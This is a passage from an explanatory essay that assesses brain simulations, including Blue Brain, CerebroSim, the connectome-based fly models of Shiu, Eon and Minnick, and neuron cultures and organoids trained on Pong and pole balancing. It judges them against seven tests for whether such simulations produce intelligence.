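| IBM's cat-scale model, 2009 | 1.62 billion | Point | Produced waves and sleep-like rhythms |
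| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | Point | Produced normal and epileptic resting activity |

CerebroSim has about 34,000 times as many neurons as Spaun, but Spaun can do more because of how it was designed. Eliasmith's group first decided what each part of Spaun should compute, then calculated the connections its neurons would need to compute it. Spaun is therefore poor evidence that intelligence appears by itself when neurons are put together, because its builders already knew how the tasks could be done. It could learn which of several choices gave the most reward, but it couldn't learn a new kind of task.

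A model of macaque cortex comes closer to what believers in emergence hope for. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jorge Mejias and a colleague connected 30 cortical areas according to measured anatomy and represented each by the average activity of its excitatory and inhibitory cells. Without training, the network could hold information in working memory, spread over many areas. Working memory is only a small part of intelligence, but here it did come from the anatomy. The model contained no individual neurons, so its success supports getting the large-scale structure right more than simulating full detail. By contrast, Senden and colleagues write that a detailed model of the entire cortex reproduced activity at several scales without performing any meaningful behaviour.

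### The seven tests

The table applies the tests from the fourth section to Blue Brain's 2015 model and to CerebroSim.

| Test | Blue Brain, 2015 | CerebroSim, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Criterion written first | None for intelligence | None for intelligence |
| 2. Fitted parameters declared and kept apart from the claim | Many values come from experiments on slices, but the fitting is complex and hard to disentangle | Weights and delays come from random distributions, and the team claims no behaviour |
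| 3. Rewired control fails | No real wiring to compare, and no task | No real wiring to compare, and no task |
| 4. Predicts interventions | Some support, from simulated whisker touches | A normal and an epileptic version, but no matching experiment |
| 5. Body cannot do the work alone | No body | No body |
| 6. Generalises and learns | No plasticity | No plasticity |
| 7. More detail or scale raises the score | Coarser models gave similar waves | The team measured computing performance, not ability |

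Blue Brain deserves some credit on the fourth test. If a simulated touch to the whiskers gives the result that experimenters saw in rats, the model has captured something about that circuit. But matching spikes is a weak standard. Frégnac notes that different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can produce the same spikes. A neuron silenced by inhibition can also look the same as one at rest, although the two would respond differently to the next input.

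Researchers could run the seventh test on these models with little new theory. Koch and Buice recommended that modellers add a mechanism only if a trained observer could detect its effect on a chosen set of measurements. Blue Brain's team could have followed that rule by comparing their model's responses to whisker touches with those of a point-neuron version. To test the claim about intelligence, they would also have needed a task for the models to perform.

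### What the absence of intelligence shows

None of these simulations showed any sign of general intelligence, but this is only weak evidence against the claim that a detailed enough simulation would be intelligent. A network with guessed wiring, no learning and no proper senses would almost certainly fail to be intelligent even if the claim were true, say 98% of the time, and would fail 100% of the time if it were false. One failure therefore multiplies the odds on the claim by 0.98, which moves someone who was undecided from 50% to 49.5%. Five independent failures would move them to about 47%.

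A faithful copy of a brain would be a stronger test. If someone scanned a mouse's brain, reproduced its connections, synaptic strengths and plasticity, and gave the copy a body, people who believe detailed simulation produces intelligence would expect it to behave like a mouse. If they put the chance of failure at only 10%, a failure would cut the odds that they are right tenfold.

Markram's critics were right that Blue Brain's simulated circuit did nothing interesting, but even a perfect model of that piece of cortex should not have been intelligent. Much of the project's data came from slices of rat brain that experimenters kept alive in a dish. Those slices consist of real neurons with their real connections, and they don't solve problems either.

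The failures count more against the cruder belief that a human number of neurons and synapses would produce intelligence however they were arranged. CerebroSim had a human number of both, but its builders drove it with random background input and gave it no way to act, so even this belief has not been properly tested. The failures are not evidence against the claim that an exact copy of a brain would be intelligent, because nobody has copied a mammal's brain.

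Nor do the lifelike patterns count in favour of the claim, since coarse models and sleeping brains produce them too.

Markram said in 2020 that, in the worst case, a builder could conclude that "all you put into the model was not enough." That is a sensible way to find out what a brain needs, but it is also the excuse of missing ingredients that the seventh test is meant to rule out.

### Learning the brain from recordings

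Some researchers now train artificial networks to predict recordings of brain activity, instead of building simulated neurons from their parts. Senden and colleagues describe a model trained on sound, speech and language that accurately predicted activity in people's brains during everyday conversation, even though its architecture did not reflect biology. Predicting brain activity well is therefore not proof that a model works as the brain does.

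On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a much larger effort of this kind. Its Digital Brain Project will record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026). The team will use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen and flow, and magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. It will then train an AI model on the recordings to serve as a "digital twin" of the human brain. Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford has not disclosed how much.

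Sandberg and Bostrom would call such a twin a simulation, not an emulation. Its great advantage over Blue Brain's approach is that the team doesn't need to know the wiring, the ion channels or the strengths of any synapses. But the recordings can't determine those details either, because each point in an MRI scan pools the activity of a great many neurons, and many different circuits could produce the same recording. And unless the team also disturbs the brain, for example with magnetic pulses, the recordings may not show how it would respond to a disturbance.

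The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the twin will be useful and the project feasible. A successful twin would predict what a scanner shows while a person works on a problem. To show that it was intelligent, its builders would have to give it problems that none of the volunteers had faced and check its answers. A model trained only to predict brain activity might have no way to answer them.

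## Judging the simulated fly

Fly modellers can download wiring that modellers of mammalian brains mostly have to guess. Anatomists have mapped the adult fly at least three times. The best-known map covers one female's brain and stops at the neck, so it leaves out the neurons that move the legs. Two newer maps include the nerve cord as well, one from a female (BANC, short for Brain And Nerve Cord) and one from a male (MaleCNS). *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) gives 155,858 neurons and 41.8 million synapses for BANC, and 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses for MaleCNS. The two flies probably differ much less than that. Minnick and colleagues point out that the software behind BANC finds only about a fifth as many output synapses on each memory cell as the earlier brain map contains.

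With the wiring in hand, researchers can run it untrained and see how much behaviour comes out.

### A brain model with one free number

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled the brain-only map as a network of identical point neurons. They took every constant from earlier work except the strength per synapse. According to Minnick and colleagues, they set that strength so that sugar would make MN9 fire, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. The sugar response is therefore no evidence for the model, but the model's other predictions were not fitted.

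To make those predictions, the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and noted which other neurons fired. They then stimulated each of the 200 most active neurons alone to see whether MN9 fired, and silenced each during a sugar signal to see whether MN9's firing rate fell by more than a fifth. They found 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can drive MN9, 14 of which were necessary for a normal response. Earlier experiments had found ten types of cell that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and eight drove MN9.

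Next came a screen in living flies. The team bred flies in which light switches on one type of cell, tried 106 types, and compared the results with the model's predictions:

| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model predicted that it would | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but answering "no" every time would have been correct for 92 of them (87%). The model's "yes" answers are more telling, because ten of the eleven types it picked do work. Eleven random guesses would have included one or two of the 14 that work. Of all 164 predictions the team tested, 91% agreed with the experiments. Excluding the 106 in this screen, 84% did.

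Biologists had thought that taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracted flies to mild salt, but in the model these neurons inhibited MN9. The inhibition was too weak to cancel a strong sugar signal, whereas bitter-sensing neurons did cancel it. Living flies behaved the same way. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to one cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. Only the first group excited that cell strongly in the model, and recordings from real flies showed the same. The synapse counts alone would not suggest so sharp a difference. It seems to come from three nearby inhibitory neurons, because silencing them in the model let the second group excite the cell too.

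The model missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which probably works by quieting another inhibitory neuron. The model has no background activity, so Phantom had nothing to quiet. It also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which seems to signal with neuropeptides, and the model does not include them.

As a control, the team shuffled the strengths of the connections. Sugar then made MN9 fire in only one of 100 runs, down from all 100. Muñoz Arias later tried finer shuffles on the two newer maps. The feeding reflex survived when he redirected connections to other neurons of the same type, but failed when he redirected them to other types in the same broad class. To reproduce this reflex, then, a builder has to know which types connect and how strongly, but not which individual cells do. This supports the claim that a generic brain would work, at least for inborn behaviour.

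### The fly that Eon "uploaded"

The fly that Eon Systems announced in March 2026 was Shiu's model connected to a virtual body, and Shiu was on the team. The video showed it walking, cleaning itself and eating. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, The Verge, 2026).

The company's own account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics model with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory events to the brain model, runs it, and reads a few of its neurons. Most of these are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. The team chose by hand what each one would do to the body:

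| Behaviour | What the team stimulated | What they read | What produced the movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grooming | Touch neurons of the antennae, when virtual dust built up | Descending neurons for antennal grooming | A ready-made controller |
| Walking and turning | Taste neurons, near food | One type of neuron for speed, two for steering | A controller trained to imitate walking flies |
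| Feeding | Taste neurons, on contact with sugar | MN9 | Movement of the mouthparts |
| Seeing | Visual neurons, driven by a separate model of the eye's circuits | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Eon calls the visual activity "decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did. The company compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but by making it Eon concedes the critics' main point, since somebody else had built and trained the part of the system that corresponds to the engine.

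Neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded" and to the lack of evidence. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted a technical report with code, so that others could reproduce the work. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted to see the behaviour measured against real flies, and noted that "the fly does not fly." Andregg had cited "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining it. The figure equals the share of Shiu's 164 predictions that experiments confirmed. If that is its source, it measures how well a brain model without a body predicts the effects of switching neurons on and off, not the accuracy of the behaviour in the video.

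The model Eon used includes estimates of both the neurotransmitters and the strengths of the connections. Software predicts each neuron's transmitter from microscope images, and the number of synapses stands in for strength. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University therefore went too far in complaining that Eon had the connections but not the neurotransmitters or the connection strengths.

Andregg replied that uploading has levels. He told The Verge that he and his collaborators thought the fly was conscious in a limited sense. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* he said that the team could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the animal's body, and that Eon planned to scan brain and body together. The idea of levels is reasonable, but it needs a scale. Carboncopies asked for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success, and Eon said it was drafting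 a framework for rating the fidelity of emulations. In its write-up, Eon said that the results do not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behavior. One eLife reviewer read the digital sphinx as mainly a response to Eon's claims, and Brunton and colleagues did show that a lifelike walk proves little.

The release of the male fly's connectome led to more demonstrations. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes videos of fly brains that supposedly played Doom, worked in Minecraft and hit targets in a music game. The maker of the music game demonstration admitted that it was overtrained on one track and did not generalise to others. Some projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have played the game without the connectome. Mineault concluded in September that producing a full loop from sensation to movement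 with an intact connectome was still a research problem.

### Fifteen pathways and a rewired twin

Minnick and colleagues published an attempt the next month, using their untrained network of 172,433 cells from the female's map. The map labels 6,404 of these cells as glia or other non-neurons, which have a negligible share of the synapses.

Before building a body for the simulated fly, the researchers chose 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew. For each one, they wrote down which neurons they would stimulate, which they would read, and what would count as success. They repeated every test on a rewired version of the network as a control. A pathway passed if the signal got through in the original network but not in the control, and the result met the criterion set for the animal's behaviour.

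The simulated fly passed seven tests. Sugar drove the motor neuron MN9 and bitter suppressed it, although Minnick and colleagues had predicted that this would fail. In two tests, neurons that detect approaching objects drove the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers the escape jump. Two steering neurons, DNa02 and PFL3, increased the drive to the legs on their own side, and a grooming neuron recruited the front legs.

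Seven of 15 is a respectable score for a network that nobody tuned, but some of the criteria were lenient. A signal could count as getting through with as little as 0.1 extra spikes a second, and sugar made MN9 fire only 1.9 times a second at the strongest stimulus. Muñoz Arias got a much stronger response after using a version of the same map with more synapses and making a few edits. The two steering neurons passed because their criterion was only more drive to the legs on the stimulated side, but that drive turned the simulated body the wrong way. If they had been required to turn the body in the same direction as the real fly, the score would have been five.

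Of the eight failures, four were pathways that were too weak, reached no leg neurons or did no worse after rewiring. The fifth, the giant fibre, failed because its electrical synapse was missing from the model. Two steering and walking neurons had a clear effect only in some conditions, such as when the rest of the network was already active. The last was a command to walk backwards, which the model couldn't detect because its leg neurons carry no information about direction. Minnick and colleagues found that a pathway usually worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input, which they offer as a prediction to test in real flies.

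### Thirty of 32 odour sources

The network was then put in the NeuroMechFly body to look for smells. Twenty simulated flies, which differed in their random inputs and starting conditions, each walked through nine arenas with 32 odour sources in total. The arenas ranged from an open field to a dense slalom of walls.

| What controlled the fly | Sources reached, of 32 |
| --- | --- |
| Real wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
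| Rewired twin | 5.80 (18%) |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

They also recorded the leg commands of successful flies and replayed them to the same body, ignoring the network's output and turning the starting direction by 30 degrees. The replays reached 2% of the sources, while flies with working senses reached 94% from the same turned start. The behaviour therefore depended on what the fly sensed along the way, rather than following a fixed sequence of steps.

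What the network contributed is a different question, and the answer lies in how the team joined it to the body. NeuroMechFly's own controller supplies the walking rhythm, and the network's leg neurons only make each leg's strides longer or shorter. A hand-written rule does the steering towards a smell. It compares the odour on the two sides of the head and shortens the strides on the stronger side, which turns the fly that way:

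stride on the stronger side = 1 − 0.8 × |*e*| × *v*, but never less than 0.3

The number *e* depends on the difference in odour between the two sides. The valence, *v*, comes from the network. It is the activity of mushroom-body output neurons that make a fly approach a smell, minus the activity of those that make it avoid one, divided by a constant. When *v* is negative, the rule turns the fly away.

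Suppose the odour is 0.2% stronger on the left. The rule gives |*e*| ≈ 0.76. With the real wiring, *v* is about 1.41, so the formula shortens the left legs' strides to 0.14 of their normal length. The lower limit raises this to 0.3, and the fly swings left. In the rewired twin, *v* is about 0.11, so the strides shrink only to 0.93 of normal and the fly barely turns.

The network receives almost no information about where the smell is. The same 0.2% difference changes the firing of its odour receptors from 120 spikes a second on each side to 120.16 on the left and 119.84 on the right. The rule takes the direction straight from the arena and passes it to the legs. The network adds only the valence, which was almost constant. The output neurons fired between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per step in all 180 runs.

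Minnick and colleagues tested this directly, in an arena with three sources, by replacing the valence with a number of their own.

| Network | Valence | Sources reached, of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real wiring | The network's own | 3.00 |
| Real wiring | Fixed at 0 | 0.00 |
| Mushroom body removed | The network's own | 0.00 |
| Mushroom body removed | Fixed at 0.7 or 1.44 | 3.00 |
| Rewired | The network's own | 0.10 |
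| Rewired | Fixed at 1.44 | 2.55 |

A simulated fly with a scrambled brain still finds most of the sources when one constant is set by hand. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their result does not show that the connectome computes the turn. In the paper's opening summary, however, they make the stronger claim that navigation "needs the measured wiring". Navigation needs the wiring only to produce a positive number, which a programmer could have supplied.

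In November Muñoz Arias rebuilt the loop and came to the same conclusion. His own simulated flies had no such rule, and a smell 15 millimetres away didn't steer them with either connectome, because its strength at the two antennae differed by less than 1%.

Minnick's rewired control, which a defender would want to cite, sent each connection to a random place anywhere in the nervous system. This left the mushroom body almost silent, with 2% of its cells active instead of 77%. Redirecting connections only to cells of the same type might have kept the valence up, since the same kind of shuffle preserved feeding for Muñoz Arias, but Minnick's team didn't try it.

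### Memory cells that never stop firing

The fly's memory for smells depends on Kenyon cells, the principal cells of the mushroom body. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of them respond to any one odour, so different odours activate mostly different cells. In Minnick's network, 68% responded to either of two test odours, and 90% of the most active cells were the same for both.

Most of these cells weren't responding to the smell. Once something had set the network going, 67% of the Kenyon cells kept firing with no odour present. Minnick and colleagues traced this to two groups of neurons that excite each other in the antennal lobe, where smell signals first enter the brain. In a real fly, much of this excitation passes through electrical synapses, but the model treats every chemical synapse of these neurons as a full-strength excitatory one. The team cut the strength of those synapses to 15%, a value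 chosen by a rule written in advance to match the share of Kenyon cells active in real flies. The model's share then fell to about 6%.

The software also labelled a pair of large cells as excitatory, though they normally quiet the Kenyon cells. Correcting the labels lowered the share only from 68% to 42%.

This turned out to matter for learning. When a fly meets a smell together with something bad, a burst of dopamine weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells onto certain output neurons, and the fly later avoids the smell. Minnick and colleagues wrote a version of this rule into the model:

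1. Each synapse keeps a record of how active its Kenyon cell has recently been, which fades over about a fifth of a second.
2. While the experimenters switch on a dopamine signal, the synapse weakens in proportion to that record and to the firing of the output neuron.
3. The weakening applies only to synapses in the parts of the mushroom body that handle bad experiences. Most of the output neurons there drive approach, so the valence drops and can turn negative.

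Each fly trained for six short episodes and then took a test. Some got dopamine with the smell and others got dopamine without it:

| Network | Training | Valence afterwards | Flies that reached the smell, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As mapped | Smell with dopamine | −0.33 | 0 |
| As mapped | Dopamine alone | −0.29 | 0 |
| One class of synapse cut to 15% | Smell with dopamine | −0.53 | 0 |
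| One class of synapse cut to 15% | Dopamine alone | 1.38 | 20 |

All the flies reached the smell before training. In the network as mapped, dopamine made them avoid the smell whether or not the two had been paired. Such an animal would not have learned that a smell predicts trouble, because any bad experience would put it off smells in general. Learning became associative, meaning it depended on the pairing, only after the adjustment. The team chose the adjustment to match the cells' activity, not the learning, so the second half of the table is fair evidence that this wiring can support associative learning.

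This is still a small piece of learning. The experimenters supplied the dopamine, although the network has dopamine neurons of its own. The arena had only one odour, so the flies never had to tell a bad smell from a good one. The reversal also depended on how the team read the output neurons. In an earlier version, they added up the activity of all of them. That sum can't go below zero, and 19 of 20 trained flies still walked to the smell. The later version is more biologically realistic because it follows experiments on which output neurons attract and repel real flies, but it was still the researchers' choice.

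### What the real wiring does by itself

The clearest case where wiring matters comes from the legs. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took the leg circuits, about 10,000 neurons each, from maps of two male flies and switched on the two neurons that start a real fly walking. They compared each circuit with at least 30 rewired versions, tuning the same three settings separately for every network.

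The leg rhythm did not need the real wiring. In one fly, 19 of 40 rewired networks could be more rhythmic than the original. But coordinating opposing muscles, such as those that bend and straighten a joint, did need it. Guan and colleagues scored this coordination as minus the correlation between the two muscles' neurons, so a pair that alternates perfectly scores 1 and a pair that always acts together scores −1. The real circuits scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the rewired versions scored at most 0.15 and 0.08 respectively. This is because, in the wiring map, neurons that excite one muscle tend to inhibit its opponent through an intermediate cell. When the team swapped inputs between opposing muscles, the score dropped below zero, although the rhythm continued.

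In Muñoz Arias's networks, by contrast, the rhythm disappeared when he shuffled the synapse counts. But he had picked the strength of the walking command at which the real wiring oscillated, then used the same strength for the shuffled networks. Liu described this bias in favour of real wiring, and Guan avoided it by tuning the networks separately.

Neither team's fly walks. Muñoz Arias ran both whole nervous systems in a body, and the legs never held it up. The fly stepped with one or two legs at a time and tipped over. The wiring did produce a reflex that resists a push on a leg joint, and in the male's nervous system the reflex persisted across all 20 variations of motor and artificial muscle he tried. Approaching objects triggered the male's escape signal, and descending neurons could raise or lower the power of the wings. He had to add engineered controllers, which the network could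 control, to get six-legged walking and stable flight.

A simulated fly's failure to walk is weak evidence that the wiring is insufficient, because these models leave out most of what a fly's nervous system has besides wiring. But the reflexes and the opposing muscles are good evidence that some of a fly's behaviour is present in its wiring, and that simulating the wiring can reproduce it even if nobody running the simulation knows how the circuit works. Shiu's prediction about the Ir94e neurons was correct, although biologists had believed the opposite.

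### The seven tests

| Test | Eon's fly | Minnick's fly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Criterion written first | None published, and the 91% figure has no explanation | Yes, for the pathways and nearly all later experiments |
| 2. Fitted parameters declared and kept apart from the claim | The controllers learned walking from real flies, and the team chose the links to the body by hand | The team trained nothing, but wrote the steering rule by hand |
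| 3. Rewired control fails | Not tried | Yes, though a single constant repairs most of the damage |
| 4. Predicts interventions | None in the body, though Shiu's brain model did well | 7 of 15 known pathways, or 5 on a stricter count |
| 5. Body cannot do the work alone | Fails, because the controllers already walk and groom | Fails for steering, because the rule works without a mushroom body |
| 6. Generalises and learns | No learning | Copes with nine arenas and learns to avoid one odour, after an adjustment |
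| 7. More detail raises the score | Not tried | Adding an electrical synapse repaired one pathway, and weakening one class of synapse made learning associative |

Shiu's model, which has no body, has a better claim to have passed the fourth test than either of the flies with bodies. Minnick's fly does better than Eon's on almost every row, mainly because Minnick's team ran controls that exposed their fly's weaknesses. The last row is encouraging for people who think detail matters, because each repair added or corrected a specific detail of the real fly. But nobody has shown that any of these repairs improves navigation, which was already nearly perfect.

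### How far this is from intelligence

A task that a simple program can do is a poor measure of intelligence. For comparison, Minnick and colleagues ran a program that was given the locations of the sources, walked straight toward the nearest and stopped if it hit a wall. It reached 29 of the 32, and a version that slid along walls reached all 32. The simulated fly did about as well with less information, but its steering rule had been written specifically for this task.

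The nine arenas are a weak test by the definition used here, because they vary the walls but not the goal or what the fly has to do to reach it. Unlike a living fly, the simulated fly can't be hungry or full, so it has no reason to prefer food on one occasion and a mate on another. It also can't look elsewhere when a smell stops leading to food, as a living fly can, because only the experimenters' dopamine signal changes what it does.

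A stronger experiment is feasible. The builders could offer several odours, let the network's own dopamine neurons determine what counts as good or bad, and remove the steering rule so that the descending neurons have to turn the fly. They could then move the food and compare the result with that of a network whose connections go to the right types of cell but the wrong individual cells. Minnick and colleagues already list the dopamine signal, electrical synapses and realistic background activity among the things to add. Muñoz Arias's results suggest that steering will be the hard part. His flies turned towards a smell only when it was strong and right beside one antenna, and only after he had added another neuron to the turning command. Even then, only the male did so.

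## Supplying learning, a body and experience

Minnick's simulated fly learned to avoid a smell, but people had to write the learning rule and switch on the dopamine. How much of this work the builders of a simulated brain must do depends on whether they copy a particular brain or assemble a generic one.

An accurate copy of an adult brain would have the original's skills and memories, which are stored largely in the connections between neurons, so nobody would have to teach it anything. A generic brain, built from data averaged over many animals, would lack them, and its builders would have to teach it and give it experience. At best it would start out like a newborn's brain. It could easily be worse, because averaging circuits that work in every animal can produce one that doesn't.

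### What a copied adult still needs

A copy whose synapses couldn't change would keep its old skills but remember nothing new. It would also need a body, and people disagree about how closely that body has to match the original. Zanichelli and colleagues give arguments for both sides. Brains work less well after losing sensation or movement, and people tune their learned movements to the size of their limbs and the strength of their muscles, so a copy might lose those skills in a different body. But people who lose limbs or have the cochlea of the inner ear replaced keep their memories and personality.

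The second side seems stronger on intelligence. Someone with an artificial leg has to learn to walk on it, and a copy could adapt to a new body in the same way. The philosophers' objection about embodied minds therefore has a practical answer for copied adults, but only if the builders correctly simulate how synapses change.

### What a newborn brain needs

A generic brain needs plasticity far more, because everything it will ever know has to come through it. In the simplest learning rule, called Hebbian, a synapse strengthens when the cells on both sides are active together. On its own, this rule runs out of control. Suppose a cell's output is *w* × *x*, where *x* is the input and *w* the strength of the synapse, and the rule adds an amount proportional to input times output:

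change in *w* = *η* × *x* × (*w* × *x*) = *ηx*² × *w*

Each step multiplies *w* by the same factor, 1 + *ηx*². If *w* grows by a factor of 1.001 each minute, the synapse becomes about four times stronger in a day and about 24,000 times stronger in a week. Modellers add stabilising terms to prevent this. But a flaw too small to notice in a few simulated minutes could ruin a week-long run, and a ten-year run would cover more than five million minutes.

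Real brains also grow new synapses and remove unused ones. Some of these changes happen within minutes, while remodelling whole branches can take days or weeks. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers still largely can't track such changes reliably, so modellers have little data on which to base a rule for growth.

Some learning also has to depend on whether an action worked. Chadderdon, Neymotin and colleagues (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning of Targeted Movement in a Spiking Neuronal Model*, trained a simulated motor cortex to rotate a single-joint forearm towards a target. Random activity moved the arm, and a signal modelled on dopamine rewarded the whole network when the hand got closer to the target and punished it when the hand moved away. This model has plasticity, reward and a body, but the body has only one joint and the researchers chose the model's only goal. A newborn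 has hunger, discomfort and other drives that make some outcomes better than others, and the builders of a generic brain would have to supply those too.

| Model | Synapses that learn | Reward signal | Body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Brain, 2015 | No | No | No |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | No | No | No |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | No | No | No |
| Spaun, 2012 | Yes, for choosing between options | Yes | Simulated arm |
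| Chadderdon and colleagues, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Forearm with one joint |
| Eon's fly, 2026 | No | No | Whole fly |
| Minnick's fly, 2026 | Yes, in the mushroom body | Yes, but the experimenters switch it on | Whole fly |

The three models of mammalian cortex with realistic cells or very large numbers of cells have no learning, body or experience. The models that learn are smaller or simpler, and their builders decided in advance what they would learn.

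### Ten years at a hundredth of real speed

Experience takes time, and a slow simulation stretches it:

time on the computer = length of the experience × seconds of computing per simulated second

Simulating ten years of childhood at one hundredth of real speed would take 1,000 years. The human-scale simulation that Modha's team ran in 2012 was about 1,500 times slower than real time, and at that speed it would take 15,000 years. The 2025 model of the mouse cortex needed up to 32 seconds to simulate each second, so simulating the roughly eight weeks a mouse takes to grow up could take almost five years. Plasticity would slow the simulation further, because the program would have to keep updating 26 billion synapses.

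Running 100 copies at once would not help, because each would get only about five weeks of experience, and nobody knows how to merge 100 such brains into one with ten years of it. The slow speed also makes it hard to teach a simulated child through conversation. At one hundredth of real speed, the child would need five minutes to hear a three-second question, so a human parent would have to speak 100 times more slowly, or software would have to do the teaching.

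The figure of 1,000 years is too pessimistic because it assumes that the simulation would stay on the same computer. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, every two years, arithmetic on chips has become roughly three times as fast, while the links between chips have become only 1.4 times as fast. If the links limit the simulation's speed and this trend continues, a simulation that starts at one hundredth of real speed and keeps moving to the newest machine would reach real speed after about 27 years. If it could then run faster than real time, it would complete its ten years of experience about 30 years after starting, with half of that experience in the last four years. A team that waited 20 years before starting would finish only about a year later than one that started immediately.

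A simulation copied from an adult brain would avoid most of this delay because the adult has already done the learning. At one hundredth of real speed, it would take almost 17 hours to solve a problem that takes a person ten minutes. A generic brain would need either a fast computer or a long time to become intelligent.

### Counting neurons across species

Some of this work would be unnecessary if having enough neurons were sufficient for intelligence, and elephants offer a test of that. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) estimated that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human average, in a brain about three times as large. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests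 that the trunk, with its roughly 90,000 separate bundles of muscle, may be part of the reason.

That leaves about 6 billion neurons for the rest of the elephant's brain, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on the number of neurons can therefore say that only neurons in the cortex count. This fits elephants and humans better, but that person then has to give up the idea that neurons are enough wherever they are in the brain.

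Wack (2026) argues in *Beyond scaling* that rodents, other primates, humans and whales have different levels of intelligence because their brains send feedback signals in different ways, and that making a brain bigger does not move it from one level to the next. This is a proposal that the paper does not test with an experiment. Species differ in how many neurons they have, how those neurons connect and what the animals experience, so comparing species can't show how much each difference contributes to intelligence.

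### Living neurons in a dish

Neurons grown in a dish come closer to separating these causes. They are real cells, with all the ion channels and molecules that a modeller might leave out, so their limits can't be due to simplified equations. But they lack a brain's arrangement, its senses and much of its chemistry.

Researchers gave such cultures bodies long before the recent publicity. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes how Steve Potter and colleagues connected one to a simulated animal, and how another group used one to control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, taught cultures to play a version of the video game Pong. The team, which included researchers from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, called the system DishBrain. Each dish held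 about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, a paper on the system's ethics.

The cells came from mouse embryos or human stem cells and grew on a chip covered in electrodes. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, which was encoded in which ones pulsed and how fast. Activity in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same brief burst, and when it missed, the culture received four seconds of random pulses. The team was testing the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to avoid unpredictable input. If the theory is right, a culture should miss less often over time.

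Over 399 sessions, the team compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. Rallies grew longer when living neurons played and received information about the ball. They did not grow longer with a dish of cell-free nutrient fluid, a culture that moved the paddle but received no information, a paddle driven by random noise, or cells that were not neurons.

A second experiment varied what happened after a miss. Cultures improved when random pulses followed a miss, but not when silence followed or when the ball bounced and play continued. The improvement therefore depended on feedback as well as neurons.

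The improvement was also modest. The human cells started out worse than the controls before overtaking them, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start. Over three days of testing, the cultures did not improve significantly from one day to the next. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-filled material with no cells in it, improved at Pong when researchers connected it to the game. Kagan's controls still count, but the hydrogel result makes improvement at Pong weak evidence of intelligence.

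The word "sentience" in the title of the DishBrain paper caused a dispute. Kagan and colleagues used it in a formal sense, to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Other neuroscientists objected in a letter to *Neuron*, which had published the paper. Most readers take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not test. A thermostat that learned when a household gets up would arguably meet the formal definition too. The dispute does not affect the results, which concern learning.

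### From Pong to poles and Braille

Later experiments used organoids, small three-dimensional pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, as well as flat cultures. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, Robbins and colleagues gave mouse organoids the task of balancing a pole on a virtual cart. The software stimulated two neurons to convey the pole's angle and used the activity of two others to decide which way to push the cart. The organoids received a training signal only after the pole fell, and only if their average performance over the last five attempts was below their average over the last twenty.

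UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) compared three training conditions: no signal, a signal to randomly chosen neurons, and a signal to neurons chosen by a reinforcement-learning program that tracked which choices had helped before. A run succeeded if it matched the top 1% of results from the best random controller. The paper reports that 46% of runs succeeded with the program's choices and 4.5% with random ones. An earlier version, from December 2024, reported 22.8% and 4.4%, and 2.3% without any signal.

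The organoids clearly changed with training, but the program that chose the signals also contributed to their performance, much as the trained decoder did for the digital sphinx. After 45 minutes of rest, the organoids' performance had returned to its starting level. David Haussler, one of the team's leaders, thinks lasting improvement will probably need organoids with several brain regions.

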